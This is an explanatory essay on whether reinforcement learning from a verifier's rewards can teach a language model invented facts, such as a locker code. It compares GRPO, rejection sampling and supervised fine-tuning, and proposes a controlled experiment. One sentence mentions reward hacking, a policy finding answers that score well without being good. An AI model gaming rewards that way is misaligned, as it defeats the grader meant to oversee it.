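# Can a reward signal teach a language model facts that only the verifier knows?

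## The question and the three ways of training

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text. Much of its later training works by grading. The model answers a question, a grader scores the answer, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that answers with high scores become more likely. The grader often has information the model lacks. An experimenter can use invented facts to test whether the model learns any of that information from the scores.

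Suppose the experimenter makes up a person, Ilse Marrant, and gives her a locker with the code 49. The grader can look up the code, but it doesn't appear in anything the model reads. During training, the model is repeatedly asked "What is Ilse Marrant's locker code?" and earns 1 point for answering 49 and 0 for any other answer. Afterwards the experimenter removes the grader and asks again. If the model now answers 49 reliably, it has learned the code from the reward, but if it is still right only about one time in a hundred, it is guessing.

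Tan, Du and Feng (2026) came close to running this test in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* They mixed questions like "What is the code of user80400?", with the answer 49, into ordinary training questions and trained the same small model in two ways. Training that showed the model the answers stored most of the codes in its weights, while training on rewards alone stored none.

The question matters in practice because many tasks have no answer key, so developers have another language model judge the answers, often one that knows more than the model in training. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes the hope that the judge's knowledge will pass to the trained model. If it does, developers can teach facts without writing them out. Otherwise, they have to get the facts into the model some other way.

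The question also matters for privacy. Tan and colleagues point out that people share the weights of models fine-tuned on data they would never publish, such as clinical notes. A hospital that kept its records inside a grader and released only the model would want to be sure that the rewards had not taught the model anything from those records.

### Where the code can sit

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. It assigns a probability to every next token (a word or piece of a word) and produces answers by sampling from those probabilities. The *verifier* is whatever grades the answers, and verifiers differ in where they would store a fact like Ilse Marrant's code.

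The simplest verifier is an answer key with a short program that compares strings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists factual questions checked by database lookup alongside code checked by running tests and proofs checked by a proof assistant. String comparison can reject a correct answer written differently from the key, such as "forty-nine" for "49". In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that exact matching on real trivia questions rejected right answers in unexpected wording, so rewards became scarce and training gained little. They switched to a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged answers by meaning.

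A *reward model* is a verifier that is a trained network and returns a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) trained its reward model on answers that a rule had already marked right or wrong. A reward model would contain the locker code only if someone had trained the number into its weights.

A language model can also act as a judge with only a prompt and no special training. Yue and Vance used such judges with and without the reference answer. If the question were about the code to an invented locker, a judge with the reference answer would have the code in its prompt. A judge without it receives only the question and the proposed answer, and returns a probability that the answer is correct. However large it was, that judge could only guess whether a locker code was right, just as the policy could only guess the code. Yue and Vance also built a grader that holds no facts. It rewards the policy for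 giving the answer that most of the untrained policy's samples agreed on. This grader is a good comparison because the policy cannot gain outside knowledge from it.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the experimenter writes the question followed by "49" and trains the policy to reproduce the answer token by token. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the policy gives to 49 after reading the question. A policy that guesses evenly among the hundred two-digit codes starts at p = 0.01. Each pass over the example raises p.

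SFT trains the policy directly on the full fact. It uses no verifier, and it doesn't matter whether the policy would ever have guessed 49 by itself. SFT is therefore the natural baseline for the other two methods, but after SFT the fact is no longer withheld from the policy.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL) the policy trains on its own answers. The variant in most of the relevant experiments is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For one question the policy samples a group of answers, say eight. The verifier gives each a reward r, and the training program turns each reward into an *advantage*:

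advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

An answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely, each in proportion to its size.

If one of the eight sampled answers to the locker question is 49, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The matching answer gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones gets about −0.38. The program then raises the probability of the tokens "49" after this question, which is the same change SFT makes but with a different multiplier. *DeepSeekMath* shows more generally that SFT, rejection sampling and GRPO all move the policy along the gradient of the log-probability of some text, and that they differ in where the text comes from and how much weight each piece gets. A reward can therefore teach a fact in principle,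 but only if the policy writes that fact first.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero; Yue and Vance add 0.0001.) The policy therefore doesn't learn even that those eight numbers were wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved the general case for right-or-wrong rewards in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With k correct answers in a group of G, the update is the average direction towards the correct answers and away from the wrong ones, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. That factor is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when the answers are all wrong or all right.

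Some researchers leave out the division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that the division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always fails or almost always solves. The extra weight probably helps with a withheld fact. By Bay and Yearick's formula, a group with one hit in eight moves the policy about 66% as far as an evenly split group if the division is kept, and about 44% as far if it is left out.

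Many RL recipes also include a *KL penalty*. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the starting model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a way to prevent reward hacking, in which the policy finds answers that score well without being good, and notes that recent work sometimes omits the penalty. The weight β was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.2 in Yue and Vance's runs, and Chaudhry (2026) set it to 0 in *Is it RL or Data?*

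For a fact the policy does not have, the penalty works against learning, because the policy has to move away from the starting model to learn the code. The objective is highest when each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). With β = 0.2, a rewarded answer gains a factor of e⁵, or about 148, relative to an unrewarded one. That raises the code from 1% to about 60%, but an answer that began at one in a million would end near 0.015%. With β = 0.04, the factor is e²⁵, and the penalty hardly restrains either answer. These figures are only a guide, because GRPO rescales the rewards. They also assume that training reaches the optimum, which it can't do for an answer it never samples.

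### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), the policy samples many answers, the same verifier filters them, and SFT runs on the accepted ones. Chaudhry drew 192 answers to each question from the untrained model, kept the correct ones and removed exact duplicates.

If guesses were evenly spread, applying this to the locker question would yield about two answers of 49. Removing duplicates leaves one training example, the question followed by "49", which is the same example an experimenter would have written for SFT. The policy produced 49 by luck, and the verifier identified it as correct. When no sample matches the correct answer, the question drops out of the training set. This happened to 5 of the 100 questions in Chaudhry's mixed-difficulty set, which were counting problems and did not test stored facts.

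RFT ignores wrong answers, whereas GRPO makes them less likely whenever the group also contains a right one. This difference matters for long solutions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) showed in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that RFT copies the invalid steps in a solution that happens to end correctly, while GRPO tends to weed them out. A two-digit code has no steps to get wrong, so GRPO's advantage should mostly disappear here.

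RFT and GRPO also differ in how often they draw samples. Plain RFT draws them once, from the starting model, while GRPO draws new ones at every step (300 steps in Chaudhry's runs), so a lucky correct answer early on makes the next one more likely. Repeating RFT in rounds gives some of the same effect, and Yang and colleagues ran it that way.

### Choosing an answer and knowing it

A verifier that holds the code is useful even if the policy is never trained. If the untrained policy guesses 300 times, with a 1% chance of guessing the correct code, 49, each time, at least one guess will be right about 95% of the time, and the verifier can pick it out. The combined output of policy and verifier is therefore nearly always right. However, the policy's weights have not changed, and without the verifier each guess still has only a 1% chance of being correct.

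This is selection at answer time. It is easy to mistake for learning because RL and RFT also sample answers and use the verifier to choose among them, but they then update the weights. Only that update can still have an effect when the verifier is gone, and as Yue and Vance put it, "on a new question the grader is not there". The locker test checks what remains in the weights without the verifier, so a result that needs the verifier at answer time does not count, however accurate the answers are.

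Majority voting is a form of selection that needs no verifier. The policy answers several times, and the most common answer is chosen. Yang and colleagues tried it with 32 samples on trivia questions and gained only a little, while RL gained much more. But the model may well have seen those facts in pretraining. Voting can't help with an invented code, because there is no reason for 49 to come up more often than 48.

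In 2025 and 2026, researchers disagreed over whether RL with checked answers gives a model new abilities or brings out existing ones, drawing mostly on evidence from mathematics and puzzles. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Chaudhry's model solved 98% of 100 test problems within 64 attempts before training. The GRPO-trained versions solved about 96%, though they were much more reliable on a single attempt. On symbol-rewriting puzzles, however, Abdulsalam and colleagues found that after RL a model could solve within 16 attempts problems that it had previously failed 1,024 times.

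Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, propose a mechanism for such gains. If a problem takes five steps and RL raises the success rate of each step from 30% to 70%, the success rate on the whole problem rises from about 0.2% to 17%. They count that as a new ability, but concede that RL "may not impart novel knowledge".

Using an invented locker code removes much of the ambiguity, because the model can't derive 49 from familiar steps and the pretraining text didn't contain the code. But this test needs a different measure from pass@k. An untrained policy has a 63% chance of guessing the code at least once in a hundred attempts, and pass@100 would then count the code as learned even though the policy had no way to learn it.

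## What counts as a verifier-only fact, and as having learned it

Ilse Marrant's locker code is a *verifier-only fact*, meaning an invented fact that the verifier can check but that appears in nothing the policy reads. The locker test works only if the policy doesn't already have the code and can't work it out, nothing in the training material reveals it, and the verifier can tell 49 from 48. Otherwise, accuracy can rise for reasons other than learning from rewards, or fail to rise because the rewards carried no information about the code.

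### Conditions on the fact

Before training, the policy should do no better than chance. Real exam questions often break this condition. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty verifiers, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One explanation is that the problems were in the model's pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes the same explanation for Qwen3-8B, which improved after training that rewarded incorrect answers. The cause is still disputed, but a fact that a model might produce after training on random or incorrect rewards can't be used to test what correct rewards teach. Even with correct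 rewards, RL on real trivia mostly raises the probability of answers the model already had, according to Yang and colleagues.

Inventing the fact removes most of this risk. The experimenter should still ask the untrained policy for each code many times and confirm that it gives the right one about once in a hundred answers.

The fact also has to be arbitrary, so that the policy can't infer it from the question or from other facts. If everyone in the accounts department had a code in the forties, rewards for some accountants would help the policy guess the codes of the rest. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) found a less obvious version of this problem in *FICTIONALQA*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on documents covering two thirds of a set of made-up events, then asked four-option questions about all of them. Accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on the events in the training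 documents, and almost as much, from 30.5% to 43.4%, on the events the model had never read about. Most of the gain must therefore have come from general patterns in the fictional material, and an experimenter who had tested only the trained events would have mistaken it for knowledge of the facts. Drawing each code at random, independently of the name and of all other codes, leaves no such patterns for the policy to learn.

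The policy also must not be able to read the fact in a prompt, a worked example, written feedback or a retrieved document. In their ordinary training questions, Tan and colleagues gave the model an invented employee's record, including an eight-digit ID, and asked it for the ID. Both SFT and RL reached 100% on records the model had not trained on, because the task required only reading. The questions about secret codes were separate and had no record attached. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, guarded against copying by dropping examples whose answer closely resembled the prompt. They also started RL from a model that had never trained on the data in question.

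Written feedback is the easiest leak to overlook. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a judge reads a hidden passage and scores each answer on several criteria, while the policy sees only the question. The training program combines the scores into a reward, so no wording from the passage reaches the policy. If the program also pasted the judge's comments into the next prompt ("close, but the code is one higher"), the policy could get the code from the comments. The accepted answers that RFT trains on are not a leak of this kind, because the policy wrote them.

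### Conditions on the verifier

A verifier that accepts 48 and 50 as well as 49 for Ilse Marrant doesn't hold her code. The experimenter can check for this before training by giving the verifier the right answer and a batch of wrong ones for every person. Yue and Vance measured such errors for judges on real trivia questions. At the default threshold, where a judge accepts any answer it rates as more likely right than wrong, judges that weren't given the reference answer accepted between 18% and 55% of the wrong answers. At the strictest threshold they accepted 1–3% of the wrong answers but also rejected about half of the right ones. Such a judge can only guess at an invented code, so no threshold would help.

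The simplest way to give the verifier the fact is an answer key. The key is exact, but a loose matching rule can reward wrong answers. Tan and colleagues rewarded any answer whose first line started with the target, so "490" would have earned the reward when the target was 49. Yue and Vance accepted any answer that contained the reference as a whole phrase. That is sensible for trivia, but with locker codes a policy could earn the reward by writing "47, 48, 49, 50", so the rule for codes should accept only a single number.

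A reward model trained on a fact may learn something cruder than the fact itself. Pappu and colleagues took 2,992 short programs that open a file. In 1,489 of them, they replaced the file path with one of 100 invented paths that looked personal, such as a research folder belonging to a "MeganCollins", and labelled these programs good. They left the other programs unchanged and labelled them bad. Before RL, they confirmed that the reward model scored the good programs high and the bad ones low, whereas a reward model not trained on this data could barely separate them.

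That check was useful, but it doesn't show that the reward model had learned which path went with which program. Every good program contained a personal-looking path, so the reward model could have separated the two groups by giving any such path a high score. Ruling this out would require scoring each program with its own path and with each of the other 99. If the reward model never learned the pairings, a null result is uninformative because the policy could not have learned them from its scores.

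A judge shown the reference needs no training. Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave their judge the fictional document, the question, the correct answer and the attempt, and it returned a verdict with reasons. Such a judge can make mistakes that string comparison can't, such as being swayed by a confident but wrong explanation. An answer key is better for short codes, because verifier errors then can't explain a null result. A judge is worth using despite its errors when correct answers can take many forms.

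### Hard cases

A yes/no fact, such as whether Ilse Marrant owns a boat, can meet all the conditions, but one correct answer doesn't show that the model learned the fact, because a guess is right half the time. The experimenter needs to ask about many invented people, half of whom own boats. If 70% owned boats, a policy that learned to say "yes" every time would score 70% without learning which people did. With 20 people and balanced answers, guessing would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time.

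A fact with 100 possible values is the most useful kind. Chance accuracy is low enough that a few correct answers stand out, but the policy will still sometimes write the right value and earn a reward.

An eight-digit number fully qualifies as a verifier-only fact. It has 90 million possible values if the first digit can't be zero, so a lucky guess is even less likely. The policy will almost certainly fail to learn the number unless the verifier gives partial credit for some of the digits. If a policy trained on all-or-nothing rewards does learn it, the experimenter should look for a leak.

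A made-up capital with a plausible name is likely to fail the test of arbitrariness. If the country is Velmoria and the capital is Velmora, the policy may guess the capital from the question. Names invented by a language model are a risk even when they don't resemble anything in the question, because language models tend to reuse names. In a question from Kirchenbauer and colleagues about which entrepreneur was behind some AI-driven ice cream carts, the right answer is Lila Sorvino, and the wrong options, taken from the answers to other questions, include Lila Harrington and Lillian Abbott. A policy trained on similar text could well favor the same names. Drawing the capital at random from a written list of, say, 128 unrelated names avoids this problem and makes chance accuracy about 0.8%.

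A false claim about a real person, such as "Marie Curie was born in Lisbon", is the most awkward case. It meets the definition if it is stored in the verifier and absent from the policy's training data. But the policy starts well below chance, because it will answer "Warsaw". If it then fails to learn "Lisbon", the reason may be that rewards can't teach facts or that the old answer was too strong to replace. Models also seem to retain such claims differently. When Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, trained models on text containing invented claims, the models retained those that contradicted common knowledge for tens of thousands of further training steps, but lost mundane ones much sooner. False claims about real people are worth testing, but separately from facts about invented people.

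### Measures of learning

The simplest measure is accuracy on the trained question after removing the verifier. Researchers often score only the policy's most likely answer, which hides partial learning. For example, the probability of the correct code may rise from 1% to 30% while another code remains more likely. It is better to record the correct answer's probability as well.

A paraphrase such as "Which number opens Ilse Marrant's locker?" tests whether the policy has learned more than a response to one string of words. "Is Ilse Marrant's locker code odd or even?" requires the policy to use the fact, though a guess is right half the time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues similarly distinguish verbatim memorisation, where a model reproduces its training text exactly, from factual memorisation, where it can answer questions about facts it met in other wording. The reward may not be the cause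 of a failure on a paraphrase, because models trained directly on a statement can also fail to use it in another form. The policy's score on these questions therefore has to be compared with that of an SFT model.

For a single fact, success within k samples has a simple formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here p is the probability of the right answer on one attempt. If training raises p from 1% to 5%, the chance of at least one right answer in ten samples rises from about 10% to 40%, even though the most likely answer may not change. The success rate within k samples is meaningful only when compared with the untrained policy's rate for the same k.

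None of these measures says why the policy got the answer right. *Counterfactual memorisation*, which Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined for ordinary training text, compares models that had an item x in their training data with models that didn't:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

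Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the texts. About 100 of the models had therefore seen any given text and about 300 had not, so the same 400 models could be used to test every text in the collection. Pappu and colleagues used only one control model, which had seen none of the data. They counted an example as memorised if the edit distance between the trained model's output and the target was at most a tenth of the target's length and the control model's output was not that close. The comparison matters for code because any competent model will close the bracket after "range(10", whether or not it has seen that line.

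For a verifier-only fact, "trained with x" in the definition has to mean "trained against a verifier that held x". The right control is a policy trained on the same questions against a verifier that holds different codes.

Tan and colleagues measured learning in *stored bits*:

m(s) = max(0, log₂|S| − ℓ(s)), where ℓ(s) = −log₂ p(s)

S is the set from which the experimenter drew the secret s, and |S| is its size. The codelength ℓ(s) is the number of bits needed to encode the secret using the trained policy's probabilities. For a code with 100 possible values, log₂|S| is 6.64 bits. If the policy gives the right code a probability of 50%, the codelength is 1 bit, so the policy has stored 6.64 − 1 = 5.64 bits. At a probability of 2% it has stored 1 bit, and at 1% or below it has stored nothing.

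The floor at zero keeps learning the answer format from counting as knowledge of the code. The untrained model of Tan and colleagues needed 9.1 bits on average to encode a code, or a probability of about 0.2%, because it also gave probability to answers that weren't two-digit numbers. Training could lower this to 6.64 bits just by teaching it to answer with two digits. But the floor also sets small amounts of real learning to zero. A policy that raised only the right code, from 0.2% to 0.9%, would have learned something, yet the formula would give 0 stored bits. Reporting the raw codelength helps, and so does dividing the probability of the right code by the total probability of all hundred codes, which removes the effect of the format.

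### Rewarded questions and new questions

Each person's code was drawn separately at random, so learning that Ilse Marrant's code is 49 gives the policy no information about Tomas Orvell's. Accuracy on people whom no training question mentioned should therefore stay at 1%, however well the training works. This means an arbitrary fact can be tested only with the question that earned the reward, or with rewordings and uses of the same fact. Good performance on a *new question*, one about a fact that no training question asked for, would be a sign of a leak.

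Yue and Vance built a grader that shows this limit. It ran each question and wrong answer through a hash function, which turns text into an effectively random number, and accepted the wrong answer if the number fell within a fixed 35% of the range. The grader applied this rule consistently, but nobody could guess it from the text. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions and 35–36% on new ones, which is the chance rate.

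A grader's general knowledge calls for the opposite test. Suppose a judge knows the capitals of many countries. If the policy improves on the capitals it practised, it may have memorised those verdicts one by one, as it might memorise locker codes. Only questions it never practised can show whether it learned more of what the judge knows, and even those can overlap with the training questions. Yue and Vance drew 750 test questions from PopQA, a collection of trivia questions, and 324 of them closely resembled a training question or had the same answer as one. They therefore reported results that might depend on the overlapping questions both with and without them.

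### Existing collections of invented facts

Kirchenbauer and colleagues built FictionalQA around 100 made-up events. GPT-4o wrote 15 documents about each event, in styles such as news reports and blog posts, and then five questions about each document, for a total of 7,500. It then tried to answer the questions without seeing the documents. The researchers discarded the questions it got right, along with exact duplicates, which left 3,036.

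To test learning from rewards, the experimenter would give the documents to the judge as the reference and hide them from the policy. The dataset was filtered for repeated questions but not for repeated answers, so two questions about one event both have the answer "Lake Ypsilon", and a reward on one could help with the other. The experimenter would also have to remove the multiple-choice options, which can give away the answer. One question asks who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon, and Thomas Bright is the only person's name among options like "tie" and "Western and Eastern". Free-text answers are hard to score in stored bits, because the number of possible names is unknown. Replacing each answer with a random draw from a fixed list would make that number known and the answer arbitrary. The experimenter would also have to repeat the blind test on the policy itself, because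 the dataset is public and newer models may have read it. The code that generates the dataset is public too, so anyone can produce a fresh set.

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on how one new text affects the rest of a model's knowledge. The experiments used Outlandish, a set of 1,320 short texts that Gemini 1.5 Pro generated. Each text contains one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The texts fall into 11 categories, which range from true facts through exaggerations and falsehoods to scrambled words. One rambling text about hurricanes ends with the claim that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. The researchers trained a model on one text at a time and computed how many times more likely the keyword became after the original text (the memorisation score) and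 after unrelated openings on the same theme (the priming score). After training on the vermilion text, for example, the model generated a statement that polluted water could be vermilion. Priming mostly occurred when the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand before training.

Outlandish would need more extensive changes than FictionalQA. It has texts rather than questions, some categories contain true or meaningless texts, and 110 texts share each keyword, so a policy could earn many rewards by saying "vermilion" whenever a question was about colour. An experimenter could keep the false texts, turn them into questions and assign the answers at random. The priming score is worth using unchanged. After the policy was trained on Ilse Marrant's code, the score would show whether it had also started to answer 49 for other people's lockers.

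### A complete design

An example experiment uses 100 invented people, whose names a program assembles from syllables. Each person gets a randomly drawn yes/no fact, two-digit locker code and eight-digit membership number, which makes 300 training questions. Another 50 people get the same kinds of facts but appear in no training question. The experimenter then makes a second answer key by reversing every yes/no answer and redrawing every number so that it differs from the one in the first key. Half of the training runs use one key and half use the other, and each group serves as the control for the other.

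In the RL arm, GRPO samples eight answers each time it visits a question and gives a reward of 1 for an exact match. Some runs should omit the KL penalty, whose weight Pappu and colleagues varied between 0.005 and 0.5. The RFT arm samples the same total number of answers as the RL arm, and the SFT arm visits each question as often as the RL arm does.

Tan and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for SFT and 10⁻⁵ for GRPO. Both rates are standard, but the tenfold difference could account for part of any gap between the methods, so the comparison should also include SFT at the lower rate.

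A fourth arm gives random rewards regardless of the answer, about as often as the answer key gives them in the RL arm. It shows what the training procedure does when the rewards contain no information. That effect is hard to predict from other people's experiments. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) lists studies in which random rewards brought large gains, no consistent gains or losses. The effect also depends on the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of the OLMo-2 model on identical answers with identical random rewards and got different results. All four arms therefore have to start from the same checkpoint. The program also has to draw a new random number for every sample, because always rewarding the same answer to a question, such as 17 for one about Ilse Marrant, would amount to using another answer key.

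A few extra questions serve as a control by including the answer in the prompt. Every trained policy should get these right; if one doesn't, its training has gone wrong. The program also logs each *matching sample*, an answer from the policy that happens to state the withheld fact. If there were no matching samples to reward, a failure to learn the fact is only weak evidence that reward can't teach it.

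With 100 people, a policy that guesses gets one locker code right on average, and gets five or more right in only about 0.3% of runs. We could then read the results on the codes as follows.

| Result on the two-digit codes | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The SFT policy stays near 1% | Training was too short or too weak to store any codes, so the other arms show nothing |
| SFT works, RL and RFT stay near 1%, and there were few matching samples | The rewards had almost nothing to reinforce, and more sampling might change the result |
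| SFT works and RL stays near 1% despite many matching samples | The policy found the codes but training did not fix them in the weights; the KL penalty and the step size are the first suspects |
| RL policies give the codes from their own key and not from the other key | The policies learned the codes from the rewards |
| RFT works and RL does not, or the reverse | Rewards can teach the codes, but one method makes better use of the matches |
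| The random-reward policy also rises well above 1% | The codes leaked into the training material, or the scoring is faulty |

The other two kinds of fact help to show where RL stops working. If SFT teaches all three kinds but RL teaches only the yes/no facts and the locker codes, then RL can teach a fact that the policy is able to guess and can fail on one that it isn't, such as a membership number. If RL fails even on the yes/no facts, and the log contains both answers from the policy, then a lack of lucky guesses probably isn't the reason. If the RL policy answers the trained question correctly but does much worse than the SFT policy on paraphrases, it has learned the code more narrowly than the SFT policy did.

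## Whether the policy ever samples the answer

The main argument against learning facts from rewards is that, for most facts, no reward ever arrives. It has four steps:

1. A reward acts only on answers that the policy samples.
2. When every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, every advantage is zero, so the group teaches nothing.
3. A policy almost never samples a fact that it has no way to guess.
4. The reward for such a fact therefore never arrives, and the policy can't learn it.

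This is how Tan and colleagues explain why GRPO stored none of the secrets they planted, and Yang and colleagues advise against RL on trivia questions that a model almost never gets right at the start. The argument is convincing for an eight-digit membership number but much weaker for a two-digit locker code, because a policy that keeps trying will guess the code fairly often.

### The odds of a match

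If the policy gives the right answer with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group of G answers contains at least one matching sample follows from the pass@k formula, with G in place of k:

1 − (1 − p)^G

For Ilse Marrant's locker code, with p = 0.01 and G = 8, the chance that a group contains the correct answer is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. The policy learns nothing from roughly 12 of every 13 groups. For her membership number, the chance is about 9 in 100 million, or 8 in 100 million if the number may start with a zero.

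| Fact | Chance of a match in a group of 8 | Chance of a match in 64 samples | Samples for an even chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 99.6% | almost 100% | 1 |
| Two-digit code | 7.7% | 47% | 69 |
| One of 128 names | 6.1% | 39% | 89 |
| Eight-digit number | 0.000009% | 0.00007% | 62 million |

These figures assume that the policy spreads its guesses evenly over the possible answers, which real models don't do. The untrained model of Tan and colleagues typically gave the right code a probability of about 0.2%, so a group of eight would contain a match only about 1.5% of the time. A policy that favours one number is also less likely to sample the others. If it answers 42 half the time, whoever the question is about, it will find a code of 42 almost at once. Any other code is left with a probability of about 0.5%, and a group of eight contains it about 4% of the time.

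However, the policy attempts each question many times during training. After 50 visits with groups of eight, it has made 400 guesses at Ilse Marrant's code. If it guesses uniformly, there is a 98% chance that at least one was right. For her membership number, the chance after 400 guesses is about 4 in a million.

Groups that give the model nothing to learn from are common in ordinary training as well. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with groups of eight answers in *Where Groups Split*, and only 45.8% of the groups on mathematics problems and 37.2% on logic puzzles contained both right and wrong answers. One common remedy, dynamic sampling, discards a group whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws another, up to some limit. On the locker question this would take 13 groups on average, or about 100 guesses, which is about as many as it would take to find a one-in-a-hundred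 answer by sampling one at a time. On the membership number it would take about 11 million groups.

### Rare answers and impossible ones

Every string of tokens has some chance of appearing in a language model's output, because the softmax function that turns the model's raw scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero. But Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that many correct answers are so improbable that no realistic number of samples would include them. With n samples, we will rarely see an answer whose probability is far below 1/n, which is the case for the membership number but not for the locker code.

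Sampling settings can make the chance of producing the right answer exactly zero, because many programs sample only from the most likely tokens. If each code were a single token and the program kept the top 20, 80 of the hundred codes could not appear until training changed the ranking. An experimenter who wants lucky guesses should turn such limits off.

Wu and colleagues also compared models before and after RL, drawing hundreds or thousands of answers to each question. One trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model had never solved, but it failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Training had made the model more reliable on a single attempt, but some rare correct answers had become rarer. Similarly, a policy that settles on a few locker codes early in training could become less likely to sample the others.

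A cleverer algorithm can't avoid the need to search. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow in proportion to how rarely the starting model produces a good answer, up to a ceiling that depends on the KL penalty. That means roughly a hundred samples for a locker code and tens of millions for a membership number.

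### Learning from wrong answers

GRPO ignores an all-wrong group because it compares each reward with the group's own mean. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) contrasts this with PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO adapts, which uses a second network to predict the reward and compares the actual reward with that prediction. Some other methods subtract the mean reward of the whole batch of questions. Suppose such a batch is mostly arithmetic questions that the policy gets right half the time, plus a few locker questions. A wrong locker code then has an advantage of about −0.5, even if the rest of its group is wrong too, so the policy could in principle find the code by elimination.

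A policy can learn a yes/no fact by elimination. If it says "yes" 99% of the time when asked whether someone owns a boat, and the person doesn't, a GRPO group has the same 7.7% chance of containing the right answer as with a locker code. But with a batch-wide mean as the baseline, every wrong "yes" makes "no" a little more likely, even if the policy has never said "no".

With a hundred possible codes, each rejection helps very little. Ruling out code 17 raises the probability of each remaining code from 1% to 1.01%. A guesser who never repeated a rejected code would need about 50 guesses on average, compared with 100 for one who forgot every rejection. Elimination therefore halves the average number of guesses at best, which still leaves 45 million for a membership number.

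A different baseline doesn't speed up learning on average either. By a standard result in RL, subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer leaves the average update unchanged. A higher baseline makes wrong answers count for more and a match count for correspondingly less. The choice matters mainly in a run that hasn't yet sampled the correct code. With a batch-wide mean, the policy slowly moves away from the codes it has tried. With GRPO, the locker question has no effect except through the KL penalty, if there is one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed this on 190 mathematics problems that a model had got either always right or always wrong in 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished, and the penalty dominated the updates.

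Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems using only its wrong answers. It then solved 94.0% of test problems on the first attempt, about the same as with GRPO (93.9%). Their analysis suggests, however, that this result gives little support to learning unknown facts by elimination. When a wrong answer loses probability, the other answers gain it in proportion to the probability they already had. This works in mathematics, where the right answer is often already among the model's most probable answers, but 49 has no such advantage as the answer for Ilse Marrant. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method refines existing knowledge.

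Elimination can even backfire for a while. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows that penalising a less likely token can push probability towards the most likely one. If the policy's most likely code is 42, rejecting 17 mostly makes 42 more likely. The paper's remedy is to penalise a wrong answer more heavily only when it is currently the most likely one. For locker codes, this should spread out the guesses, which would at least improve the odds of finding a code the policy rarely guesses.

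Other methods get a training signal from groups where every answer is wrong by treating some wrong answers as worse than others. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) weights wrong answers by the policy's confidence. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another method, RL-ZVP, which uses the policy's uncertainty about each token. Confidence and uncertainty both come from the policy, so the verifier contributes only the fact that eight particular codes were wrong.

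### Partial credit and easier questions

A verifier can make rewards more frequent by giving credit for partly correct answers. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) does this for a calculation whose answer is 117. An answer of 118 earns 0.6 because the model reaches it by doing the calculus correctly and making one mistake, which is to overlook an overlap. Other answers earn credit for their steps. Partial credit doesn't help a policy that answers 48 for Ilse Marrant's locker, because nothing in that answer is close to right.

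The experimenter could give credit for each correct digit, which would make even the membership number learnable. The policy has about a one-in-ten chance of guessing any given digit, so a group of eight guesses includes the correct one about 57% of the time. But each score would then reveal much more about the answer. Success would show that a policy can learn a number from detailed scores, which is a weaker result than learning it from right-or-wrong rewards. A name drawn at random from a list has no parts to grade separately.

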